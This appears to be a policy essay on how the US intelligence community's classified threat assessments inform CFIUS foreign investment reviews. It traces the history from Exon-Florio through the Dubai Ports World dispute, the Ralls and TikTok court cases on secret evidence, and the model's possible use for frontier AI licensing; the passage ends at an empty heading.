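# Intelligence Threat Assessments in US Foreign Investment Reviews as a Model for Frontier AI Licensing

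## How a foreign investment review uses intelligence

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal departments, chaired by the Secretary of the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. The deals it can review are called covered transactions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, these include mergers and takeovers that could put a US business under foreign control, smaller stakes in businesses that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and some purchases of real estate, such as land near a military base.

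CFIUS may consider only national security, not other national interests, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Guidance Concerning the National Security Review* (2008). A takeover that would close a factory or hand a famous brand to a foreign owner is outside its remit unless the deal also carries a security risk.

### Who files and who votes

The companies involved start most cases. The buyer and the business it wants to buy file a notice together, usually voluntarily, according to *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The notice describes the deal, the parties, and anything the US business sells to the government.

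Companies file voluntarily because clearance from CFIUS gives a deal a "safe harbor", which means the committee can reopen it only in narrow circumstances, for instance if the parties lied. A deal that nobody filed stays open to review indefinitely, and the President can order the buyer to sell what it bought long after the deal closes. CFIUS can also start a review on its own. Filing is mandatory for some parties, including foreign governments taking a substantial interest in certain sensitive businesses and buyers of some companies that make export-controlled technology. According to the Congressional Research Service, CFIUS reviewed 207 full notices and 140 declarations in 2025. Declarations are much shorter than notices and get a quicker answer.

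The committee has nine voting members: the Secretaries of the Treasury, State, Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy, the Attorney General, the US Trade Representative and the Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. CFIUS's *Committee Composition* lists the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and the Secretary of Labor as non-voting members. The Secretary of Agriculture joins for deals involving farmland or the farm industry.

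GAO's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2018) reports, citing Defense Department officials, that the committee seeks consensus on every case, though no law requires it to. "Vote" is therefore a slightly misleading word for what the nine members do. Before CFIUS clears a deal, each member agency confirms to the Treasury, through a politically accountable official, that it has no unresolved concern. An agency that disagrees can take the matter to higher officials and eventually to the President. A single department can therefore hold up a deal, a power the DNI lacks.

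### Three ways a case can end

The first possible outcome is clearance. CFIUS concludes that the deal leaves no unresolved security risk, or that another law, such as export controls, already deals with the risk, and it notifies the parties in writing.

CFIUS can also allow the deal with conditions. Lawyers for the government and the companies negotiate a mitigation agreement, a binding set of terms meant to reduce the risk. It might restrict who can log in to certain computer systems, or require the company to keep supplying the government. Officials check compliance for as long as the agreement lasts, using site visits and outside auditors, and can fine a company that breaks the terms. The Congressional Research Service reports that CFIUS adopted such measures for 25 notices in 2025, about 12% of the total, and was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions at the end of that year.

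If conditions on a deal would not resolve the security risk, CFIUS refers the case to the President, who alone can prohibit the deal. The President must first find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might take action that threatens national security, and judge that other laws do not give adequate power to address the threat. Presidents have issued 11 orders blocking deals since 1990, though two of the orders were not enforced. The most recent order, in 2026, blocked a Chinese-linked purchase of the semiconductor firm EMCORE.

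That small number understates how often CFIUS stops deals. Officials typically warn the parties when they intend to recommend a prohibition, and some companies abandon the deal rather than wait for a public order that names them. In 2025, parties abandoned seven deals because CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or because they refused the terms on offer. Others withdraw, rework the deal and file again.

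### What the Director of National Intelligence does

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates the intelligence community, the group of US agencies that includes the CIA and the NSA. Reuters' *Jay Clayton Sworn in as U.S. Director of National Intelligence* (2026) reports that Clayton took the post in August 2026 and oversees 18 agencies. The DNI's staff work in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

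When a notice comes in, ODNI gathers what intelligence agencies know about the foreign side of the deal and writes it up for the committee. The full version is a classified National Security Threat Assessment, or threat assessment for short. In some cases the DNI may instead send a shorter memorandum of basic threat information. Either way, the DNI provides analysis and takes no position on whether the deal should go through.

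This division of labour runs through all US intelligence work. Analysts sift raw material, such as intercepted messages, informants' accounts and company records, and judge what is going on or what will probably happen next. The result is called finished intelligence. Policy advice recommends an action, and intelligence analysts are not supposed to give it. An analyst can write that the fund is likely to share the company's designs with its government, but is not supposed to recommend blocking the sale.

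ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive that binds every agency in the intelligence community, forbids analysts to let policy preferences influence their judgements. Analysts must also express probability in terms from a fixed scale that runs from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". On this scale, "likely" means a chance of 55 to 80% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. Confidence is a separate measure of how good the evidence is. An analyst could call an event very likely while having little confidence in the sources, and the directive bars putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence so that readers do not confuse the two. Analysts must also explain the limits of their information. In a CFIUS case, the DNI must also identify collection gaps, which are relevant things that the agencies know they lack information about.

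Under the same directive, analysts must also spell out the implications of their findings and not avoid a hard judgement for fear of being wrong. A threat assessment can be damning about a buyer, but it must stop short of making the recommendation.

The DNI is a political appointee, and the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton on a party-line vote of 51 to 47, as ABC News reported in *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence* (2026). The separation between intelligence analysis and policy therefore depends on rules and on people willing to keep them. ODNI has an ombuds who hears analysts' complaints that someone has distorted their work for political ends. Under the U.S. Code, the DNI has no policy role on CFIUS beyond supplying analysis.

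The DNI has no vote but still influences CFIUS decisions. The law firm Freshfields, which advises investors on these reviews, argues in *ODNI Releases 2025 Threat Assessment* (2025) that the intelligence community "sets the table" for every CFIUS decision. Before CFIUS can impose conditions or send a case to the President, it must produce a risk analysis that includes credible evidence and an assessment of the threat. A department that wants to stop a deal therefore needs to identify a threat, and the DNI provides the main account of it. The committee can also draw on other material, including the parties' filings and public information.

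### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The risk analysis has three parts, and CFIUS uses the definitions in its regulations:

- Threat is a function of a foreign person's intent and capability to take action that would impair US national security. ("Person" here includes companies and governments.)
- Vulnerability is the extent to which the nature of the US business leaves national security open to harm.
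- Consequence is the potential effect on national security if the threat actor exploited the vulnerability.

In a hypothetical deal, a foreign fund wants to buy an American company that makes infrared sensors for guided missiles. The fund and the company file a notice, Treasury staff circulate it, and the Defense Department, which buys the missiles, leads the case with the Treasury.

The intelligence agencies assess the threat, so they study the fund and say much less about the sensor company. Suppose they report that a foreign defence ministry put up most of the fund's money, that the fund has twice bought engineering firms in other countries and moved the key staff home, and that the ministry's missile programme is short of this kind of sensor. These findings are evidence of intent, and the earlier purchases are also evidence of capability. If the agencies cannot tell who owns the last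 fifth of the fund, the committee needs to know about that collection gap. The threat may also come from someone other than the buyer. Freshfields notes that the assessment can cover a relevant third party, which matters because the fund's managers might be sincere while a ministry is ready to pressure them.

The departments on the committee assess the other two parts, vulnerability and consequence. For vulnerability, Defense engineers can find out whether the company's designs are secret, whether a new owner could open the files, and whether any other factory could make the sensor. For consequence, they can work out what a rival military would gain from the designs, or how many missiles would go unbuilt if deliveries stopped. GAO found that the Defense Department's lead office for CFIUS sends notices to more than 30 organisations inside the department, then combines their comments and drafts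 the risk analysis if the case goes to a full investigation. The roles overlap somewhat, since some parts of the department also contribute to the DNI's threat assessment.

One deal can raise several risks. According to Simpson Thacher's *CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation Guidance* (2026), the Treasury published a chart of the eight most common risk categories on July 29, 2026. The chart separately lists the leak of sensitive know-how ("technology transfer"), the loss of a product the government needs ("supply assurance") and tampering with the product's quality ("product integrity"). The sensor deal could raise all three, but the evidence for each might differ, because a fund that is eager to copy the sensors may not want to stop selling them.

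A mitigation agreement here might include conditions like the samples in the chart. The company could keep the missile designs on separate systems that the fund's people cannot access, promise to supply the Pentagon for a set number of years, and pay for an outside monitor. If officials doubted that such terms would hold against a buyer this determined, they would refer the case to the President.

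CFIUS would probably clear the deal if the same fund instead wanted to buy a company whose sensors switch on the lights in parking garages. The agencies' findings about the fund would hardly change, since its owners, history and ministry would be the same. But the company has no government customers, its sensor design is decades old, and a dozen competitors sell something equivalent. There is almost nothing to exploit, and exploiting it would have little effect.

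A serious threat can still produce a low risk. In its 2008 guidance, the U.S. Department of the Treasury described risk as depending on how threat and vulnerability interact and on the potential consequences. The guidance gives no numbers, but the logic is close to multiplication, because one factor near zero keeps the product small however large the others are. Similarly, if a pension fund from a close ally bought the missile-sensor company, the vulnerability would be as great as before, but the risk could still be low because nobody intended to exploit it. Officials would still want to verify the lack of intent. A careless owner can also be a problem, since the 2026 chart lists unintentional technology leaks as something to prevent.

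People outside the process easily mistake a grim threat assessment for a verdict on the deal. The DNI has described one actor, and the committee still has to decide what that actor could do with this particular business and how much it would matter.

### From foreign buyers to AI models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. AI licensing requires developers to get government permission before training or releasing certain models.

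Officials deciding on such a licence could learn a good deal about the model by testing it, but much less about which foreign services are trying to steal it, or which criminal groups are already using similar models and for what. Intelligence agencies have some of that knowledge, and the United States has been reviewing some frontier models since 2026. Something like the DNI's threat assessment, written by people who have no vote and recommend nothing, might bring intelligence about adversaries and misuse into licensing decisions, but it is not obvious that this approach fits frontier AI. In a CFIUS case the foreign buyer is a named party to the deal, while the applicant for an AI licence might be an American company that is not under suspicion.

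## 1988 to 2007: How the threat assessment became law

CFIUS began in 1975 as a body for monitoring foreign investment, with no power to stop a deal. Congress changed this in 1988 with the Exon-Florio amendment. According to the House Financial Services Committee's *National Security Foreign Investment Reform and Strengthened Transparency Act of 2007* (2007), a report on a later reform bill, the amendment let the President suspend or prohibit a foreign takeover that might threaten national security. The President delegated investigations to CFIUS, which had 30 days to review each deal. If concerns remained, it could investigate for another 45 days, and the President then had 15 days to decide.

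In 1992 Congress added the Byrd Amendment, which required the longer investigation whenever a company controlled by a foreign government tried to buy a US business and the purchase "could affect the national security". Officials and senators later interpreted that phrase very differently.

Presidents hardly used the new power. By spring 2006, CFIUS had considered more than 1,600 deals and investigated 27. A President had blocked only one, a Chinese state company's purchase of the aircraft parts maker MAMCO in 1990. These figures come from the Senate Banking Committee's *Examination of the Exon-Florio Amendment* (2007), the record of a March 2006 hearing. Officials at the hearing also explained how intelligence reached CFIUS.

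### Intelligence by custom

CFIUS asked the intelligence agencies about foreign buyers even though no statute required it. In 1998, a decade after Exon-Florio, the government created the Intelligence Community Acquisition Risk Center, which wrote threat assessments of these buyers. The center came under the Director of National Intelligence after Congress created that post in 2004.

Robert Kimmitt, then Deputy Secretary of the Treasury, described the process to the Senate Banking Committee. The Treasury sent a request through intelligence channels, and the center canvassed offices across the government and returned one assessment for the whole intelligence community. By 2006 the Treasury was requesting an assessment in every case, and it generally arrived by day 23 of the 30-day review. That left the departments about a week to read it and decide. To gain time, the Treasury could request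 the assessment before the companies formally filed.

Most departments on CFIUS also had their own intelligence offices, which contributed to the joint assessment and advised their department's officials directly. Officials could therefore receive information about a buyer from both the joint assessment and their own office, and the two might disagree.

At the March hearing, Senator Paul Sarbanes summarised the criticisms of CFIUS in a September 2005 GAO report. GAO found that the Treasury defined threats to national security too narrowly, and that the committee avoided 45-day investigations for fear of deterring investors, which left only 30 days for difficult cases. GAO also found that the Treasury required roughly the same evidence to open an investigation as the law required for a President to block a deal. The Defense Department and others thought the standard for opening an investigation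 should be lower. According to the House Financial Services Committee, GAO was also concerned about poor coordination in assessing threats.

Kimmitt rejected the idea that the Treasury was holding the security agencies back, since any one of them could force an investigation by refusing to sign. But he acknowledged a concern that intelligence analysts had to rush. He had already discussed GAO's findings with the same senators on October 20, 2005, three days after lawyers for a Dubai company met informally with the Treasury.

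### The Dubai Ports World deal

In November 2005, Dubai Ports World (DP World), a port operator owned by the government of Dubai, offered to buy the Peninsular and Oriental Steam Navigation Company (P&O), a British firm. The offer was £3.2 billion, according to a London *Times* headline listed in a U.S. Senate hearing record. Senator John Warner told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2006) that the investment stood at $6.8 billion by February 2006, with about a tenth of it in the United States. P&O did business at 21 ports on the US Atlantic and Gulf coasts, according to Beisecker's *DP World and U.S. Port Security*, though most of the later argument was about six large ones.

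The sale to DP World covered facilities within the ports, not the ports themselves. Stewart Baker, the head of policy at the Department of Homeland Security, told senators that it included 24 of about 800 regulated facilities in the ports concerned. He said that a terminal operator has a pier, a crane and a parking lot for cargo, and that foreign companies already ran most American terminals. Senator Robert Menendez of New Jersey disagreed, saying that anyone who thought terminal operators had nothing to do with port security was living in "la-la land".

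Treasury staff identified port security as the main issue and sent the companies to Homeland Security. On November 2, Treasury staff asked the DNI for an assessment, which arrived 33 days later, on December 5. The companies filed their formal notice on December 16, which started the 30-day review period. The committee had received the assessment 11 days earlier, so the 30-day limit cannot explain any weakness in the analysis.

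The assessment covered whether DP World had the intention or capability to threaten national security. FreightWaves' *DHS officials defend review of Dubai port operator* reports that John Negroponte, the first DNI, later told Congress that a special unit had judged the threat to be low. Officials who briefed the Banking Committee's staff said repeatedly that the process had turned up "no derogatory information" about the company.

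Richard Shelby, the committee's chairman, asked what it meant to approve a deal on that basis. Kimmitt replied that "no derogatory information" described one kind of conclusion that intelligence analysts reach, and that each department still had to satisfy itself that the deal was safe. Shelby's question was still a good one, because the phrase can mean either that analysts looked hard at a company and found nothing wrong or that they know very little about it.

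The Coast Guard's analysts had put the second possibility in writing. Their assessment was dated December 13, eight days after the DNI's product arrived, according to a press report quoted by the blogger Steve Benen. The Vindicator's *Coast Guard raised concerns over port deal* reports that the analysts found "many intelligence gaps" about whether the two companies' assets could support terrorist operations, and concluded that the gaps ruled out an overall threat assessment. The gaps concerned DP World's operations, its personnel and foreign influence over it.

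Meanwhile, Homeland Security negotiated a letter of assurances with the companies, its first in a port deal. DP World promised to stay in security programmes that were voluntary for everyone else and to hand over records about its US operations on written request, without a subpoena. The letter circulated within the committee on January 6, 2006. The Defense Department had sent the filing to 17 of its agencies and organisations, and none objected. CFIUS cleared the deal on January 17 without a 45-day investigation.

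Officials at or below assistant secretary made that decision. Kimmitt told the senators that he learned of it only in February, and that his boss, the Secretary of the Treasury, learned of it from him.

### The revolt in Congress

The deal drew little notice in Washington until PSA, a rival operator from Singapore, dropped out of the bidding. Members of both parties then attacked the deal. In late February, officials told the Senate Armed Services Committee that every agency had agreed it posed no threat, according to Government Executive's *Administration officials say port takeover underwent rigorous review* (2006). DP World tried to calm the opposition by offering to file again and asking for the full investigation.

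The next day, February 27, Senator Susan Collins released an unclassified excerpt from the Coast Guard's assessment, according to FreightWaves' *Coast Guard intelligence report raised concerns about DP World*. The excerpt badly damaged the administration's claim that the review was thorough, because it showed that government analysts had found they could not complete a threat assessment.

Officials gave three explanations that do not quite agree. Baker told the Senate Banking Committee that the full Coast Guard report had taken the gaps into account and still concluded that the purchase posed no significant threat. In later written answers, Homeland Security described the concern as preliminary and said that the review had resolved it as more information came in. Truthdig's *Warnings on Terrorist Infiltration of UAE Never Addressed* reports that, according to Negroponte, DP World had pledged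 to supply whatever information was missing. Senators Collins and Joseph Lieberman charged that nobody had ever dealt with the warnings.

A comment by Senator Evan Bayh also suggested that the intelligence had been incomplete. At the Banking hearing, the day after a closed session of the Intelligence Committee, he said he had the impression that other parts of the government had relevant information that never reached the review, partly because of timing.

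Many senators were angrier about how the Byrd Amendment had been applied. They thought it had required a 45-day investigation, because Dubai's government owned the buyer and a change of hands at major ports plainly "could" affect national security. Kimmitt said that government lawyers had consistently advised since 1992 that an investigation was necessary only if a security concern remained unresolved after the first 30 days. Of 92 deals involving government-controlled buyers since then, five had gone to investigation.

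President George W. Bush backed the deal and promised to veto any bill against it. DP World filed again on March 3, but on March 9 it announced that it would transfer the American operations to a US owner, which made a veto unnecessary. It later said it expected to agree on a sale within four to six months. CFIUS rejected the new filing on March 31 because the deal it described no longer existed.

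CFIUS had also asked for an updated threat assessment. The National Intelligence Council, part of the DNI's organisation, delivered it on April 5, five days after that rejection and too late to affect the outcome. The assessment drew on checks of senior DP World staff against terrorism-related records. Kimmitt reported that the process had produced no credible evidence of terrorism-related activity by the company or its managers.

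### What Congress wrote down in 2007

Practice at CFIUS changed before the law did. Companies filed 113 notices in 2006, 74% more than in 2005, and CFIUS opened seven full investigations, as many as in the previous five years combined. The House Financial Services Committee still wanted a statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Exon-Florio Foreign Investment Provision*, the House and the Senate each passed a reform bill on July 26, 2006, but the session ended before they could reconcile the two. The *Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007* became law exactly a year after those votes.

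The U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*, as amended by the Act, requires the DNI to "expeditiously carry out a thorough analysis of any threat to the national security" from any covered transaction and to "seek and incorporate the views of all affected or appropriate intelligence agencies". The analysis is due within 20 days after CFIUS accepts the notice, though the DNI may start earlier and add to it later. If the case goes to a full investigation, the DNI must ensure that the agencies keep collecting and reporting relevant information.

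The Act makes the DNI a "nonvoting, ex officio member" of CFIUS, meaning a member by virtue of office, under a heading about the Director's "independent role". The Director receives every notice but "shall serve no policy role on the Committee, other than to provide analysis". The 2017 edition of the U.S. Code has the same wording, so these terms lasted until Congress rewrote the law in 2018.

The House's version from February 2007 had been different in several ways.

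| | Practice in 2006 | House bill, February 2007 | Act, July 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNI's place on CFIUS | Attends meetings, no vote | Not a member | Member without a vote |
| Time for the analysis | Usually by day 23 | "Adequate time" | 20 days from acceptance of the notice |
| Other agencies' views | Gathered by custom | Required, along with requests to two Treasury offices on sanctions and financial crime | Required |
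| Can the DNI's findings force a full investigation? | No | Yes, in some complex cases | No |

The House bill did not make the DNI a member of the committee, but it gave the DNI's findings more force than the final Act did. It required the committee to investigate if the DNI identified "particularly complex intelligence concerns" and the committee could not agree within 30 days on how to reduce the threat. The final Act dropped that requirement and made the DNI a member. This looks like a compromise with Senator Christopher Dodd, who had asked at the March 2006 hearing why the DNI was not on the committee and introduced the Senate's reform bill in June 2007.

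The 20-day deadline is stricter than the old practice or the House bill. It guarantees the departments at least ten days with the analysis before the first review ends, but analysts may need more than 20 days for a hard case. The ports assessment took 33 days, though it would still have met the deadline because the Treasury asked for it six weeks before the companies filed. The Act's permission to start early therefore matters, but it helps only when the parties or the Treasury give the analysts advance notice.

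Other parts of the Act dealt with what had most angered Congress. A deal that would give a foreign government control now had to go to a full investigation, unless the heads of the Treasury and the lead department, or their deputies, jointly determined that it would not impair national security. CFIUS also had to send Congress a signed notice or report after each case it closed.

### Why the intelligence chief got no vote

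In 2006, several senators observed that a committee on national security had no member whose main job was to know about threats, and they wanted to give intelligence a larger role in its decisions. Dodd suggested adding the DNI and the Director of the CIA to the committee and creating an intelligence subcommittee to comment on every deal. Senator Mike Crapo asked why neither Director was a member. Senator Charles Schumer wanted an intelligence or homeland security agency as co-chair because he thought the Treasury cared too much about attracting investment.

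In a written answer to Bayh, Kimmitt gave the official reason against giving the DNI a vote, which was that the DNI's role was to supply intelligence and "not to issue policy judgments based upon that intelligence". He had sounded more relaxed at the hearing, where he listed DNI membership among the senators' suggestions and said that the DNI or a representative always came to his meetings with other deputies anyway.

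The House Financial Services Committee's bill required senior officials at the Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce to sign every decision, so that Congress would know who was responsible. The DNI would supply the analysis but have no part in the decision. The bill also barred intelligence agencies from leading the tracking of deals that companies had withdrawn.

The timing probably helped this view, because Congress had reorganised the intelligence agencies only in 2004. During the ports row, Senator Carl Levin reminded the Senate Armed Services Committee that a main aim of the reform had been objective assessments and a willingness to "speak truth to power". He was speaking about intelligence in general, but the same worry applies to CFIUS, because an official who has voted to approve a deal has a reason to play down later evidence against it.

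The ports case gives little support to those who wanted the DNI to vote. Negroponte's analysts rated the threat as low, so in January 2006 he would presumably have voted with everyone else to clear the deal. He would then have had to produce the updated assessment in April after approving the purchase himself. Having no vote spared him that conflict, at least formally, but he was already defending the first assessment in public while the administration that appointed him was defending the deal.

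The Coast Guard better illustrates the problem the rule is meant to prevent. It gathered intelligence about port operators and also regulated them, and it belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, which had a vote. When the department asked whether the deal needed further restrictions, the Coast Guard consulted its own analysis and said no. That answer may well have been right, but the same organisation had described the gaps and then decided that they did not matter, and senators could not tell whether it had based that decision on new facts or a policy judgement.

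Keeping the DNI out of the decision also means that a Director with serious doubts about a deal has to persuade a department to force the longer investigation. The House's trigger would have dealt with this problem without giving the DNI a say on the outcome, since it could only add time. It might not have helped in the ports case, because the DNI raised no alarm in its own assessment.

A plain statement of what the agencies did not know would have helped. The 2007 Act required the DNI to gather other agencies' views, which addressed Bayh's complaint about information left on desks and might have brought the Coast Guard's doubts into the main assessment. It did not require the DNI to tell the committee about gaps in intelligence collection, and Congress did not add that duty until 2018.

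## Since 2012: Courts and the classified assessment

The 2007 Act did not require anyone to show the buyer the DNI's classified threat assessment. The Federal Judicial Center's *Keeping Government Secrets* reproduces for judges the legal definition of classified information, which is material that the government has determined needs protection from disclosure for national security reasons. A foreign buyer has no right to read such material.

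Until 2014, CFIUS withheld unclassified as well as classified material. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the government had no obligation to share any of the basis for its decisions with the parties, and typically shared none. That changed after a company that had bought four small wind farm projects sued the President.

### Wind farms near a bombing range

Ralls Corporation was an American company owned by two Chinese executives of the Sany manufacturing group. It looked for American sites where it could install Sany's wind turbines and demonstrate them to the US industry. In March 2012 it bought four companies that held the land rights, power contracts and permits for wind farms in north-central Oregon, each planned to have five turbines. According to the D.C. Circuit's appeals ruling, *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014), one of the four sites was inside restricted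 airspace around a US Navy bombing zone, and the other three were within seven miles of that airspace.

The Navy urged Ralls to move the fourth site to reduce conflicts with low-level training flights. Ralls moved it, but the new location was still inside the restricted airspace. Ralls claimed that dozens if not hundreds of foreign-made and foreign-owned turbines already stood in or near the western part of that airspace. Government lawyers later conceded that other foreign-owned turbines stood nearby.

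Ralls completed the purchase before it told CFIUS. It filed a 25-page notice on June 28, answered the committee's questions and gave officials a presentation. On July 25 CFIUS ordered it to stop construction, clear its stored materials and stay off the sites. An amended order a week later barred Ralls from selling the companies until it had removed everything from the land, including the concrete foundations.

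On September 28, 2012, President Barack Obama prohibited the deal and gave Ralls 90 days to sell. Using the statute's wording, his order cited "credible evidence" that Ralls might take action that threatened national security. CFIUS had not told Ralls what the threat was, and nobody showed it any of the evidence. The concern may have been that a turbine site inside restricted airspace would be a good place to watch military aircraft. Ralls also had to guess, and it could not rebut the concern if it guessed wrong.

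### What the D.C. Circuit required

Ralls sued and lost at first. The trial judge, Amy Berman Jackson, reasoned that Ralls had bought the companies knowing a President might undo the deal, and had passed up the chance to get clearance first. She also thought the notice it had filed and its meetings with officials had given it enough of a hearing. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed her decision on July 15, 2014.

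The government argued that no court could hear the case, because the statute exempts the President's decisions to block deals from judicial review. The judges accepted that they could not review whether Ralls was a threat. But they found no clear evidence that Congress had meant to stop courts from hearing constitutional complaints about the procedure, such as the one Ralls had made.

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking property without due process of law. Ralls already owned the wind farm companies when the President acted, and its interests were worth $6 million, according to the trial court's record. To decide how much process the government owes, courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards and the government's interest.

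The court relied mainly on its earlier cases about the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations. In one of these, it had held that the government could not deprive a group of a small bank account without first showing the group the unclassified evidence and letting it respond. The judges concluded that a company losing its wind farms was entitled to at least the same protections.

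The judges held that before the President blocks a deal, the government must notify the affected party, give it access to the unclassified evidence behind the decision, and let it rebut that evidence. CFIUS can do all this on the President's behalf during its own review. Ralls's presentation was not enough, because the company could not address concerns it did not know about. The judges were unsure whether a better process would have changed the President's mind, but they still found a clear violation of the Constitution.

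The ruling does not require the government to disclose classified information or the President to reveal his thinking on sensitive questions. The judges also left open whether executive privilege, which lets a President keep some internal deliberations confidential, might protect even unclassified papers. They sent the case back to the trial court with instructions that Ralls should see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to respond, according to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014). Under the ruling, a President could still block the deal again after hearing the company's response.

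In *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014), the law firm Debevoise doubted that the decision would directly help most companies. It noted that parties generally file before closing, when their property interests are still contingent, and that the court had stressed that Ralls's interests were complete. Oddly, a buyer who asks permission first may therefore have a weaker right to see the evidence than one who buys first and files later. The cautious buyer usually has less to lose, though, since it has not yet taken over the business.

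### The 2018 rules for lawsuits

The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 allows a company to challenge a CFIUS action or finding only in the D.C. Circuit, so it can no longer start in a trial court as Ralls did. The Act kept the older rule that courts may not review the President's decision to block a deal.

When judges need classified or otherwise protected material from the committee's record to resolve a case, the Act requires that they receive it *ex parte* and *in camera*, meaning without the other side and in private, and that they keep it under seal. The provision does not require the government to write a summary for the company or let a lawyer with a security clearance read the material on the company's behalf.

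Congress also exempted these lawsuits from some protections in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Normally the government must notify people before it uses the results of such surveillance against them in court, and they can argue that the surveillance was unlawful. In a CFIUS case, a company could lose partly because of intercepted messages and never learn of the interception.

### TikTok and the sealed filings

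TikTok, the social media app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, had far more contact with CFIUS than Ralls did. Negotiations over a mitigation agreement in 2021 and 2022 included, by TikTok's count, at least 14 meetings or calls and nine written presentations (D.C. Circuit, 2024). Officials rejected TikTok's final offer. After a series of classified briefings, Congress passed a law in 2024 that barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok in the United States after January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold it.

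TikTok challenged that law rather than a CFIUS decision, so the 2018 rules did not govern the case, but the same problem came up. The government redacted the classified parts of its brief and evidence and asked to show the full versions only to the judges. The cover of the Justice Department's *Public Redacted Brief for Respondent* (2024) lists three ODNI lawyers, including the acting general counsel. The DNI takes no position on deals that CFIUS reviews, but ODNI's lawyers can still defend the government's position in court.

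TikTok opposed the secret filing. As a fallback, it asked the court to appoint a special master, an outside person who handles part of a case, to reduce the harm from evidence it could not see. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the court refused and decided the case on the public filings alone. It upheld the law on December 6, 2024. Three days later, TikTok complained in its *Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024) that the government had relied heavily on secret submissions. It also said the government had admitted having no evidence that China had ever manipulated what Americans see on the app or misappropriated their data.

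The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), and it too set the classified evidence aside. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Classified Evidence in the Tiktok Case* (2025), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch as "pleased" with that choice. He thought secret evidence in court raised "obvious constitutional concerns".

Both courts relied on the public evidence alone, so neither had to say what it would have done if the classified evidence had been decisive. The law professor Erwin Chemerinsky found the public evidence too weak, arguing in the ABA Journal that nobody had explained how China could use information about TikTok's users to damage national security. If the classified filings did explain this well, secrecy weakened the government's public case as well as TikTok's defence.

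Courts have been more willing to accept secret evidence in cases about terrorism and sanctions. *People's Mojahedin Organization v. United States Department of State*, a D.C. Circuit ruling on a group's terrorist designation, cites an earlier decision that rejected a charity's objection to classified evidence it had not seen. In *Abdul Waked Fares, et al v. John Smith, et al*, the same court applied its terrorism cases to people whom the Treasury had named as drug traffickers. They could ask for the record behind the decision, but due process entitled them only to the unclassified parts. If a CFIUS case depended on a classified threat assessment, these rulings would favour the government, though Gorsuch's opinion suggests at least one justice would be uneasy.

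### Evidence that the buyer cannot correct

Secret evidence is unfair to the person it harms and makes mistakes harder to find. In *Ralls*, the D.C. Circuit cited a 1959 Supreme Court case about a revoked security clearance, which held that people must see the government's evidence so that they can show it is untrue. Justice Gorsuch quoted the same principle in the TikTok case.

The buyer is often the only participant who knows that a fact is wrong. Suppose an assessment lists an army general as part owner of the buyer, an investment fund, but he sold his share five years ago. CFIUS might not know about the sale, and a judge who read the assessment in private would have no reason to doubt the claim. The fund could correct the error with one document if it knew what was in the assessment. Judges reading alone can still catch some errors, such as a confident conclusion that rests on one doubtful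 source, but they have no opposing party to point out facts missing from the file.

The government replies that disclosure would expose its sources. A quotation from a small private meeting could show a foreign intelligence service who had talked. The danger is greater in CFIUS cases than in many others because the buyer may belong to the government the Americans are spying on. A hostile state could even propose a deal partly to find out what Washington knew about the buyer. Agencies might also keep their best material out of the threat assessment if they expected the buyer to see it, which would leave CFIUS worse informed.

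This is a good reason to protect sources, but it does not justify keeping every fact in a classified document secret. *Ralls* entitles a party only to the unclassified material, and officials decide what to classify, so they can reduce what the party receives by classifying more. *Overclassification's Impact on Civil Liberties* (Koppuzha, 2017) examines both excessive classification and the due process problems of administrative decisions that rely on secret information.

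### How much a summary can repair

An unclassified summary gives the substance of the evidence and leaves out details that would identify a source. Its usefulness depends on how specific it can be. In the case of the hypothetical fund that wants to buy a maker of missile sensors, the fund's earlier purchases of engineering firms are probably on public record, so officials could name them, and the fund could explain why the key staff moved abroad. Officials might also be able to say that a defence ministry supplied most of the money, and the fund could respond with its accounts.

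The report that the ministry's missile programme is short of sensors, however, may come from someone inside the programme, so a summary that protects the source might say only that a foreign military wants the technology. The fund could deny that it planned to help but would have no way to test whether the report was true.

TikTok knew that officials had rejected its offer partly because some user data would still flow to China, ByteDance could still exert control, and the government lacked the means to monitor compliance. TikTok could contest those points with technical evidence, and it filed several expert statements in court. Officials also did not trust ByteDance to comply in good faith. If that distrust rested on intelligence, a better description of TikTok's software would not have removed it.

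Summaries can also mislead. According to Homeland Security, the Coast Guard excerpt released during the Dubai ports dispute gave a more worrying picture than the full report. In a CFIUS case, the government would write the summary and choose what to leave out. A judge could compare the summary with the original only if the case reached court.

Courts have not required the government to explain its decisions in full. *Opinion and Order* (2016), from a federal trial court, describes objections from several people on the No Fly List, which bars them from boarding aircraft. They complained that even after the government revised its procedure, they had not received a full statement of the reasons they were listed. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the government on due process in an opinion by Judge Fisher (2019).

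CFIUS can fix some problems by asking questions early, without disclosing any intelligence. If the agencies do not know who owns the last fifth of the fund, the committee can ask the fund and check the answer, revealing little more than that the agencies did not know. Questions and summaries work best for facts about the party under review. They would help much less if a party's case depended on strangers' intentions, as a rejected AI developer's might.

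## The 2018 law and the assessment it requires

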